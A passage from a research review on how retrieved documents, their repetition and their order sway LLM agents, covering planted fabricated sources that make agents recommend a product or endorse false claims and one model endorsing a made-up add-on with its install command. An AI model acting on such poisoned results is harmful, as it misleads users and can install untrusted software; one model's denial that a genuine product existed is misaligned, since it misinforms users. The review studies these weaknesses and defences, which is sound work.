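Chen and colleagues then examined what made the manipulation work, using only Gemini 3 Flash. They varied how many fabricated sources supported the product, whether the sources looked distinct, and where they ranked among the ten results. The product appeared in 39% of answers with one source, 55% with two distinct sources, and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. Moving the fabricated results between the top, middle and bottom of the list had no significant effect for either of the two multi-source manipulations (p = 0.27 and p = 0.89).

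Rank had no significant effect on the agent, unlike the large effects in the search experiments on people, probably because the agent received all ten results. However, this result comes from a single model, and rank may still have a small effect.

Gemini 3 Flash gave more weight to three sources than to one, which would have been right if they were independent. It treated their variety as a sign of independence, but one party was behind all three. Someone who knew that would have treated the second and third sources like the extra complaints from a slanted ranker, as items they would have seen whether or not the product was any good.

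Counting only outright recommendations misses some of the influence. Chen and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the planted claim. Under the most elaborate manipulation, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's answer to clean results.

The two most resistant models appeared to resist manipulation for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged results that looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched less and seemed to rely more on information from its training. Both methods had drawbacks when Chen and colleagues asked for help choosing add-on software for an AI agent. With clean results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten scenarios, and in eight it denied that the genuine product or its add-ons existed. GPT-5.4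 mini answered all ten well with clean results. With manipulated results, it endorsed a made-up add-on in all ten and gave the command to install it, although it had almost never been misled in the main test.

### Repetition and independence

Other experiments conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings on repetition. Naphade collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents that took one side or the other. On 200 of these questions, each of four models received documents that opposed its initial answer. In one condition the documents were distinct, and in the other they were rewordings of a single document. All four models changed their answers more often after the rewordings, by 6 to 12 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-8B, for example, switched on 67.6% of questions with distinct documents and 76.5% with rewordings.

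When there were only one or two documents, Llama 3.1-70B found distinct documents more persuasive than rewordings, but rewordings overtook them as the list grew. The rewordings were also much less persuasive when the context already held one document from each side, although smaller models sometimes still favoured them.

The studies probably disagree because they gave the models different information about the sources. Chen and colleagues repeated a source that was recognisably the same each time. Naphade left out web addresses and dates, and every rewording looked like a new document, so the models couldn't recognise the copies and discount them.

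Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found no significant benefit from either exact copies or rewordings. Their questions were about invented events, so the models had no prior knowledge of them, and the documents did not contradict one another. Repetition may matter mainly when the repeated claim conflicts with a model's existing opinion or with another claim.

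Many models distinguish copies from independent evidence when the text states where each report came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) separated three things that usually occur together: repeating a report, adding a second speaker who passes on the same report, and adding a speaker with a separate observation. For Qwen3.5-27B, repetition changed choices by 2.0 points, the second speaker changed them by 5.7, and making that speaker's evidence separate changed them by a further 58.7. Separate evidence changed choices by 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

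That ability isn't dependable. In another part of the same benchmark, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence, whether the sources were independent changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. Models that check medical claims can give these papers too much weight as separate evidence, even though models can recognise that they come from the same trial.

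Ordinary news creates the same problem without anyone intending it. Ten outlets may print one agency's story, so a ranker that returns all ten articles has found only one source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that newsroom rules count independent sources rather than publications, and proposes that systems check whether a later report adds information or only repeats an earlier one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* applies the same warning to teams of agents, since three agents that search the same collection may provide much less evidence than three independent opinions.

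If k sources have normally distributed errors of equal size, with a correlation of ρ between them, they provide as much evidence as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent sources. Five complaints with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones. If each complaint favours a claim by 2 to 1, the five together favour it by only about 3.2 to 1, rather than the 32 to 1 they would if they were independent.

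### What retrievers prefer

Retrievers also have biases that can slant a list even when nobody manipulates it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers that compare texts by their embeddings. These retrievers favoured short documents, documents that mention the query's subject early or repeatedly, and documents that use its exact words. Given a choice between a document containing the answer and an artificial one with all these features but no answer, they chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Models given the retrievers' preferred documents did 34% worse than models given no documents.

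In the shopping-app example, a complaint that repeats "payment error" may rank above one that describes an afternoon of trying to buy shoes and mentions the double charge in the last line, even though nobody decided that the second complaint mattered less.

The preference for early information comes largely from training. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight language models of varied design as retrievers, each on four sets of examples separately. Three sets each kept the relevant passage in one place, either the beginning, middle or end of the document, and the fourth mixed the three equally. All eight models favoured whatever position their training had emphasised. For instance, when the answer was near the start, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on a measure of ranking quality after training on early passages, but 0.415 after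 training on late ones. When the answer was near the end of longer texts, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702 respectively.

Training on the balanced set reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%, with little or no loss in average quality on tests that spread the answers evenly. Common benchmarks can hide this benefit. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark whose evidence is mostly near the start of documents, the models trained on early passages averaged 0.491, while those trained on the balanced set averaged 0.357. A developer who picks a retriever by such a score may pick the more biased one.

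### Balance, diversity and independent sources

The most obvious remedy for a one-sided list is to show both sides. Naphade recommends deliberately retrieving dissenting documents, because models that saw open disagreement were harder to sway by repetition. In the earlier version of Usman's study, the number of runs in which Llama chose remote work recovered from 10 of 20 to 19 when each batch in the feed had two persuasive posts and three random ones. With posts written by another model, the same mixture brought the number back only to 13. Gemma's answers didn't recover at all.

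The October results are less reassuring. A dossier that represented both sides evenly still shifted decisions by between 0.117 and 0.483, and a warning about the ranker also failed. Balance removes one ranker's slant, but the documents still influence the agent because they give it new information. An agent that would have recommended remote work may move towards a compromise simply because half of what it read was against it.

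A list split evenly between two kinds of items can also be slanted. If one customer in ten has had a payment fail, a list in which half the items are about failed payments suits an agent looking for bugs but misleads one estimating how many customers are unhappy. The developer has to decide what the list should represent before anyone can say whether it is balanced.

The evidence for diversity is stronger when the question has a factual answer. Ross and colleagues gave four small models up to five documents that all supported the correct answer. Drawing those documents from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopedia entries, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. The gain remained when they excluded documents that contained the exact wording of the answer, so it didn't come only from adding a clearer source.

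Diversity also makes a false claim more convincing. Ross and colleagues used only documents that supported the right answer, while the distinct sources in SearchGEO all supported a planted answer. Variety strengthened the effect in both cases. A retriever that rewards variety without checking where documents come from would help whoever supplies the most varied set of pages. Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because it detects pages that share wording but not pages that share an origin.

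Chen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where claims come from, checking whether sources are independent and following citations back to their origin. They didn't test these measures, but they did test a defensive system prompt with instructions to scrutinise sources and cross-check claims. It lowered the planted product's success rate on all three models they tried. The rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

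Information about sources helps only if the model acts on it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified which of two sources had the better track record 99.5% of the time, but its choices didn't change when the researchers swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source and always switched its choice after the swap. A harness that labels each document with its origin could therefore protect one agent but not another.

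Some developers instead tell the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested that instruction in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems whose answers can be calculated exactly. Two sources each issued three reports about a hidden fact, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how much each source's reports depended on one another. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports if they erred separately, 1.7 or 1.3 at intermediate levels of dependence, and one if they were pure copies.

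When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded good evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165, and its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Before using the instruction, a developer needs to know how much the agent's sources depend on one another and how the model weighs them without it.

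## Changing the order of the same documents

Suppose the shopping-app agent receives the same 20 complaints on two mornings, but in a different order each time. Its software puts all 20 in the context both times, so any consistent difference in what the agent does is an order effect.

A model is permutation-invariant if changing the order of its documents makes no difference. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the same answer to each question in every order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only the same average accuracy, which a model could achieve while getting different questions right in each order.

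Most experiments use the average. Researchers take questions with one correct answer, put the document that contains it at several positions among documents that don't, and measure accuracy at each position. They then calculate:

position gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

If a model is right 80% of the time when the answer comes first, 70% when it comes in the middle and 78% when it comes last, the gap between its best and worst positions is 10 percentage points.

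### "Lost in the Middle"

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Lost in the Middle*. They used 2,655 real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. For each query, the model received one passage with the answer and 9, 19 or 29 others that a retriever had scored as relevant but that didn't contain the answer. They then moved the answer passage to different places in the list. With 20 passages, three of the models scored as follows.

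| Position of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| No documents at all | 56.1% | 48.3% | 35.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was more accurate when the document containing the answer was near the start or end of the list than when it was in the middle. With that document in tenth place, the model did worse than with no documents. Its accuracy differed by 22 points between the best and worst positions, but Claude-1.3's differed by only 4.2, so the size of the effect varied widely between models even in 2023.

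Liu and colleagues checked whether the dip occurred because the other passages were too hard to tell apart from the right one. When they used random Wikipedia passages instead, accuracy rose but the dip remained. They also had models look up a random code in a list of up to 300 pairs, a task with almost no language in it. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, while several other models failed most often when the pair was in the middle of the list.

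Another test is relevant to the prediction that a rank label matters by itself. Models may have learned to expect the best search results first, so Liu and colleagues shuffled the passages that didn't contain the answer and told the models the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came later. The models may have treated rank as a sign of relevance, but most of the U-shape remained. The test changed the order and the description together, so it can't isolate the effect of the description.

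### Why models favour some positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from other tokens. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the final layer, so a document can affect the answer only if its information reaches that last token.

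In most language models, a rule called the causal mask allows each token to draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows why this favours early text. An untrained model hasn't learned which tokens are relevant, so each token draws about equally on everything it is allowed to see. Take a text of three tokens:

1. After one layer, the first token still contains only itself. The second is half itself and half the first token. The third contains a third of each.
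2. In the next layer, the third token averages these three mixtures. All of them contain some of the first token, but only one contains any of the third.
3. The first token's share of the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61%. The second token's share is 28% and the third's is 11%.

More layers strengthen this effect. For a long text, Chowdhury derives a formula for the influence of each position, [ln(1/x)]^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!, where x is how far through the text the position is, from 0 to 1, and H is the number of layers. A value of 1 means an even share of influence. With four layers, a token 1% of the way through has about 16 times an even share, and one halfway through has about 6% of an even share.

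This calculation leaves out residual connections, which add each token's old state to the new mixture and so help the last token keep its own information. If each layer takes half from the old state and half from the average, the shares of the first, middle and last tokens become 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now has the least influence, which gives the U-shape.

Chowdhury found the same shape in an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers. The shape was steeper after training, when the most influential position had roughly 1,000 times the influence of the least influential one, up from roughly 100 times before. Training also added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

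Models also represent the order of tokens with a position encoding. Some encodings reduce attention to distant tokens, which favours recent text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculated how this trades off against the causal mask. If the encoding applies a penalty of m for each token of distance, and the network has t layers, the most influential token is about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. With 24 layers and a penalty of 0.1, that is about 228 tokens. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, so deeper models favour earlier text more.

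In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues combined the causal mask, residual connections and position encoding in one theory, and estimated the strength of the residual connections separately for each layer. They tested the theory's predictions against the measured influence of tokens in 30 pairings of trained models and datasets. The average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for Wu and colleagues' theory, which leaves out residual connections.

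Training data can also teach a model to favour certain positions. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and models trained to recall only the last few items did best near the end. Models trained on both tasks recalled items at the beginning and end better than those in the middle. T5, a model that can read its input in both directions, showed no preference for the beginning when trained to recall whole lists.

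These accounts differ on how much of the U-shape comes from a model's design. Chowdhury found the U-shape in untrained models, but Wu and colleagues found only a bias towards early items when they trained small networks on data with no preferred position. Their networks showed a U-shape when the data favoured both ends and the network had a position encoding.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change at each position would alter the final state, and doesn't claim that this is the same as accuracy. A model can learn to find a relevant passage even through a weak connection. The model's design probably creates the tendency, and training determines how much it affects the answers.

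### Where things stand in 2026

Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with newer models. They gave each model 20 documents and put the one with the answer in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. They used 500 questions in each of four languages, and turned off the models' longer reasoning modes. Some of the position gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
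|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, though DeepSeek-V4 did no better than the much smaller Qwen3-32B in three of the four languages. Most models still did slightly better when the answer was near the beginning or end.

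Some of the remaining gap may be chance. The gap is the difference between the best and worst of five results, so random variation tends to widen it. If a model's true accuracy were 75% at every position, and researchers tested each position with a separate sample of 500 questions, the average gap would still be about 4.5 points. Li and colleagues reused the same questions at each position, which reduces this variation. Even so, GPT-5.2's gap in English is only about ten questions out of 500, so the model may have no real position preference in English.

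The improvement since 2023 is harder to measure because the new test used different questions and random documents alongside the right one. The right document is easier to spot among random ones than among the similar passages in the main 2023 test.

According to Li and colleagues, models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering are nearly immune to position bias. In the test with 20 documents, the evidence for this comes from two DeepSeek models, whose accuracy varied less across positions with reasoning turned on. To find out why, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In 38% of them, the model without reasoning had failed to resolve a conflict between documents. In 28%, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The other cases had no clear explanation.

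*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) offers a possible reason. Once models had found the relevant information, its position made much less difference to whether they reasoned correctly, so position seems mainly to affect whether they find it. A model that reasons at length can go back over the documents and write down what it finds, which also puts a copy of the information close to the answer.

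### When misleading passages compete with the answer

The standard test has one useful document and many that are easy to reject. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) show in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that real search results also include documents that are harder to reject. They measured how misleading a passage is by giving a model only that passage and the question, and telling it to decline if the passage lacks the answer. The passage's "distracting effect" is the probability that the model answers anyway, which is above 0.8 for a hard distractor and below 0.2 for a weak one.

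Embedding-based retrievers put at least one hard distractor in the top ten for more than 60% of queries. Better retrievers found more relevant passages but also more misleading ones, because both closely match the query.

In a controlled test, the researchers moved the answer through a list of five passages and measured the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Other passages | Answer 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
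|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard distractor 3rd | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| Hard distractor 5th | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Placing the answer last helped the model most, and placing the hard distractor last hurt it most. A prominent position makes any passage more influential, whether the passage is right or wrong.

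Clever reordering gains little because the position that raises accuracy when it holds the answer also lowers it when it holds a hard distractor. Suppose the best position adds four points to accuracy in the first case and subtracts four in the second. If the ranker's top passage contains the answer for 55% of questions and is a hard distractor for 35%, moving it to the best position raises accuracy by 0.55 × 4 − 0.35 × 4, or 0.8 points.

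Cuconasu and colleagues found a similar result with real search results. They tested two methods: putting the highest-ranked passages in each model's best positions, and keeping likely distractors out of those positions. Neither did significantly better than shuffling the passages for any of the four models, which ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, scored 71.7% with the first method and 71.0% with shuffling. The ranker's original order scored lowest or tied for lowest for all four models, although the differences were mostly small.

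### Stable averages and unstable answers

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in each of two document orders, it may get as few as 40 right in both. Up to 60 answers could then switch between right and wrong, even though the position gap is zero.

The *Stable-RAG* experiments found instability of this kind. Zhang and colleagues gave models five documents, including one with the answer, and compared the 120 possible orders. The documents totaled less than 1,000 tokens, so a long context can't explain the results. The researchers kept the models' randomness close to zero, so the differences came mainly from the order.

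They also fixed the answer document in one position and rearranged the other four. For Llama 3 8B, the rate of wrong answers caused by rearrangement was 50.8% when the answer was first and 84.4% when it was last. The paper's definition doesn't make clear whether this is a percentage of questions or of rearrangements, so the comparison between positions is more useful than the exact figures. The result shows that the order of the irrelevant documents matters too, which the standard test can't detect because it moves only the answer.

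Average accuracy changed far less. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the retrieved documents, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.8 points across three sets of questions for five existing methods of making models more robust. A developer who looked only at these averages could conclude that order hardly matters, even though many users would get a different answer after a shuffle.

### Charts and mixed documents

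Agents also read screenshots, charts and scanned pages. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested four models from 2024 on sets of three items, one containing the answer. On charts, GPT-4o scored 73% when the right chart came first, 71% when it came second and 81% when it came last. The 10.7-point gap between its best and worst positions was almost twice the 5.7-point gap on text.

The pattern varied by model. Llama 3.2's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve for text, but it fell steadily from the first position to the last for charts and for mixtures of images and text. Mixing images and text didn't reliably make the problem worse, since GPT-4o's gap was smaller on mixtures than on charts alone.

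Longer lists increased the gap for all four models. As the number of charts rose from 3 to 20, Qwen2-VL's gap grew from 3.2 to 13.7 points and GPT-4o's from 10.7 to 15.2. Retrieving more items makes the right one more likely to be included, but also makes its position matter more.

### From right answers to choices

All these experiments measure accuracy on questions with one right answer, and choosing among goals is a different task. An agent can find a refund period in one document, but when it decides which complaint to work on, several may be equally reasonable, and no document contains the correct choice.

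A weak preference for the first item can matter much more when the model is otherwise undecided. Suppose coming first multiplies the odds that a model picks an item by 1.5. If the model already favours the right answer by 99 to 1, putting that answer first raises its chance of being picked from 99% to 99.3%. If the model is evenly split between two complaints, putting one first raises its chance from 50% to 60%. An accuracy test would barely detect a preference that changes one in ten close decisions.

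A small position gap therefore can't show that order has little effect on an agent's priorities. But the effect isn't always large: Usman found no significant effect on a small model's workplace decisions in a matched-order control.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tested a task closer to professional judgment, asking models to choose between an original machine-learning research design and a tampered version. The models often picked the original in one order but not the other, and usually leaned consistently towards one position. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models reported less confidence and reasoned for longer when the original came second. The pattern was strongest for Claude Opus models and much weaker for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

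### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the documents before each run. Any single answer still depends on the order, but the ranker's top item no longer has an advantage every time. Over many runs, a consistent push towards one complaint becomes random variation. The results from Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that shuffling reduces accuracy on factual questions little or not at all. Shuffling is a poor choice when the order carries information.

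Developers can also run the model on several orders and combine the answers. Covering every order takes 120 runs for five documents and more than 3.6 million for ten. Rotating the list so that each document appears once in every position takes fewer runs, one per document.

Combining answers from different document orders makes them more consistent, but not always more accurate. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of orders, a majority vote over five random orders is right about 68% of the time. If the model is right in only 40% of orders, the vote is right about 32% of the time. Voting also works poorly for open-ended tasks, where five runs may produce five different repairs. An agent has to combine its decisions before it acts, because actions such as sending refunds can't be averaged afterward.

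Another option is to put the question before the documents as well as after them. Because of the causal mask, the model processes documents that come before the question without any information about what the user wants to know. When Liu and colleagues tried this, performance on the code-lookup task became nearly perfect, but the position effect with real documents changed little.

With position-invariant attention, the software gives every document the same range of position numbers and prevents documents from drawing on one another. Rearranging them then leaves the model's calculation unchanged, apart from tiny rounding differences. But the model can't use one document to interpret another until it reaches the text that follows them all, and its original training may not have prepared it to read this way.

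Milder changes to position encoding give no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested Ms-PoE, which rescales the position numbers without retraining the model. When the answer came first, Ms-PoE reduced Llama 3 8B's rate of wrong answers after rearrangement from 50.8% to 31.4%. The model's average accuracy barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.5%.

Retraining can make answers more stable without extra runs at the time of use. *Stable-RAG* runs a model on all 120 orders of each training question's documents, groups the resulting internal states, and trains the model to prefer the correct answer in every order. For 15,000 training questions, this takes 1.8 million runs before training begins. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy rose to 52.3%. But ordinary preference training without the focus on order reached 50.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on making the model less sensitive to order. With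 the answer in last place, the rate of wrong answers after rearrangement was still 73%. *ReFilter* (2026) instead adds a component that weights each retrieved token, and its accuracy fell less after shuffling than a standard system's.

Longer reasoning is the simplest remedy for a developer who already has a suitable model. It takes more computing and time, which may rule it out for an agent that has to respond immediately. It may also fail when a choice has no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain their reasoning before making choices that measured their attitude to risk. Position bias became stronger in all four, and in one it also reversed direction. These were small models prompted to reason, so the result may not hold for large models trained to reason at length. A developer who relies on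 reasoning to protect an agent's priorities should still test it by reordering the choices the agent will face.

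## Result order when the agent has to search and open pages

*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that a page of search results is designed for a human reader, who scans from the top and pays less attention further down. An agent receives the whole page at once, but it still has to choose which results to open, and each one it opens uses a step.

A small early difference can grow because what the agent reads shapes its next query. Suppose that moving the double-charge complaint to the top of the list raises the chance that the agent opens it from 50% to 70%. If opening it always prompts a search for payment problems, and the agent reads three more complaints from that search, the reordering adds an average of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, payment complaints to its context, whereas reordering a fixed list adds none. Searching can also shrink the difference,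 because a second query may find evidence against the first result.

### The Stellenbrook Symposium

Xiao and Yu used small fictional "worlds" to test how result order affects agents that search. A program filled templates with made-up names and dates, so the models couldn't answer from memory. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three of the world's 20 documents support the right answer, Ines Ashdown. Two name Maren Morrow instead, and the other 15 support neither.

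The agent's first search returned these three results:

1. The symposium's bulletin, with a snippet that breaks off after "directed by Maren".
2. *Recollections of the Stellenbrook Symposium*, with a snippet that breaks off after "directed by Ines".
3. A document about an unrelated person called Maren Marek.

In the other condition, the first two results swapped places and nothing else changed. The agent had three tool calls, and each search or opened document used one, so after its first search it could open two documents, or open one and search again. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened both relevant documents, reported that they conflicted, and didn't choose between them.

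Ten models each faced 200 such worlds in both orders. The order effect is the share of trials in which a model adopted the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first, minus the share when the document supporting the right answer came first. For comparison, the models also answered without searching, with the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt.

| Model | Order effect when searching (points) | Order effect with all evidence supplied (points) | Searching trials with no choice |
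|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

When the models had to search, result order had a statistically significant effect on every model except Claude Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in about 69% of trials when the document supporting it came first and about 3% when it came second. When all the evidence was in the prompt, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

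### What the comparison can and can't isolate

The large gap between the two columns comes partly from how little evidence the searching agent could see. The full set of documents favoured the right answer by three to two. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant results had one document for each name and no calls left. It had no good reason to prefer either name, so even a weak preference for the first result could decide the answer. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions differ in the evidence available as well as in the effort of opening it. The experiment never gave the agents many calls, so the effect might fade if they could find the remaining documents.

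The documents were also typically only 17 or 18 words long, so a nine-word snippet showed about half the text, often including part of a candidate's name. A snippet from a real web page shows much less of the text, which could strengthen the effect of order because the agent knows less about the pages it skips. But full pages could also weaken the effect, because they may contain dates, authors and other grounds for trusting one source over another.

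Refusals to choose make some models look less sensitive to order than they are. Xiao and Yu counted a refusal as not adopting the wrong answer, and GLM-5 refused in 89% of trials, so its small effect comes from the few trials in which it chose an answer. In those trials, it chose the wrong candidate at least 15 out of 17 times when the wrong document came first, and at most once out of 27 times when the right document came first. Order largely decided GLM-5's answer when it gave one, though refusing was a reasonable response to one document supporting each side.

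The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, which also depends on the details of the search tool. In two earlier versions of the experiment, the researchers inserted a document at the top of the results instead of swapping two, so the agents often saw different documents as well as a different order. The effect was positive for every model in both versions, but for Claude Opus 5 it was 7 points in one and 36 in the other. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 9.3 points when the inserted document left the set of results unchanged, compared with 45.5 in the final design.

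### Unopened and overridden evidence

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached wrong answers in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials, and it never adopted the wrong answer in those 58. In the other 142 trials, it adopted the wrong answer 61 times (43%).

Some of those 61 cases are scoring errors. The scoring rule counted any incorrect answer that contained the wrong candidate's full name, even if the model had only mentioned it. A later check of selected answers found eight such cases for Opus 5. Removing them lowers the rate to 37% but doesn't change the pattern.

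Two models tended to pick the side that came first in the results, even after reading both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document supporting the right answer in 193 of 200 trials but adopted the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. MiniMax M2.5 did so in 66% of 181 trials.

The agents chose which pages to open, so the figures can't prove that Opus 5 would have answered correctly in the other trials if it had opened the second document. They do show that a record of opened pages is an incomplete check. A developer could see from the logs that Opus 5 had skipped the opposing source, but GPT-5.6 Sol's logs would show that it had opened both.

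### Larger searches

Rank mattered much less in an experiment with agents that write long research reports. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on 100 research tasks, running each system on three different models. Each query returned ten results, including planted documents that supported a false conclusion. The final report endorsed that conclusion in 66.2% of cases when the planted documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when they were spread out, and 64.5% when they were at the back. The rate varied with placement by no more than six percentage points for any pairing of system and model.

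These agents could run many searches and keep reading, so a low rank was less likely to keep a document out of the report. In the symposium experiment, the agent had to choose between two directly opposed documents with almost no budget left. Order probably matters most when an agent can open only a few results and has little else to help it decide.

Timing had a much larger effect than rank. Zhu and colleagues found that reports endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of cases when the false material was introduced before the research began, 44.2% when it was introduced partway through, and 85.5% when it was introduced just before the system wrote its report. This suggests that early errors don't always compound, and that later research gave the agents chances to contradict or displace the false material.

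SearchGEO also found no significant effect of rank, but most of its search results included the page text, so the agent usually didn't have to choose which pages to open. For one kind of manipulation, Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 77% at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, but with only 44 questions, this difference could be due to chance.

Ranking first can even put a page at a disadvantage. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) placed a page about a fictional product first, fifth or tenth in an agent's initial results. The agent opened the page and recommended the product least often when the page came first. They tested only one model and didn't report statistical significance, so the result doesn't establish a general penalty for ranking first. It is still evidence against assuming that agents open results from the top down, as people tend to.

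### From results to the next query

An agent's early reading can also change what it decides to investigate. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a research agent that runs a first search, uses the results to write a list of subtopics, and then searches for each one. When the researchers planted more misleading documents among the results, the agent's report became more misleading. This could have been because the agent had more false evidence to read, or because the documents had changed its list of subtopics.

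To find out which, Pan and colleagues took the lists from runs with few and with many planted documents, and tried each list with both amounts. When the agent worked from the list that the documents had influenced less, adding more of them made no difference to the report, because the agent's queries rarely concerned the false story. Switching to the more heavily influenced list made the report considerably worse, even with few planted documents. Restating the user's original question whenever the agent planned its next searches reduced the damage.

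This finding appears to conflict with the timing result from Zhu and colleagues, in which early material did less harm. However, one study measured a single false conclusion, and the other measured the share of the report's claims that matched a false story. The agent's later research may correct a false claim more easily than a poor choice of subtopics. That would fit the agenda-setting prediction that attention shifts more than stance, but neither study tested it directly.

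Letting an agent search and read more doesn't necessarily correct an early slant. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the agents could follow links from one page about the fictional product to others. They recommended the product more often when they were allowed more searches and page visits, and most of the increase came from the first extension of that limit. The additional pages they read often belonged to the same connected set.

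Searches can also narrow without anyone planting documents. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find the earlier papers that had inspired a piece of research. The top 100 results from an ordinary retriever contained 70% of those papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest. About half of the papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. In one case the researchers traced, the follow-up queries narrowed to a subtopic and missed the papers outside it.

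### When the user guesses wrong

A user's guess can narrow a search before the ranker returns anything. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu asked an agent who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Some versions of the question included a wrong guess, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and a request to check it. Three documents supported each candidate, and the agent could make up to eight tool calls.

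The wrong guess significantly reduced accuracy for six of the nine models with usable results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The table shows how often four of the models found and opened evidence for the right answer, first without the guess and then with it.

| Model | Search returned the evidence | Agent opened it | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
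| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 43.5 |
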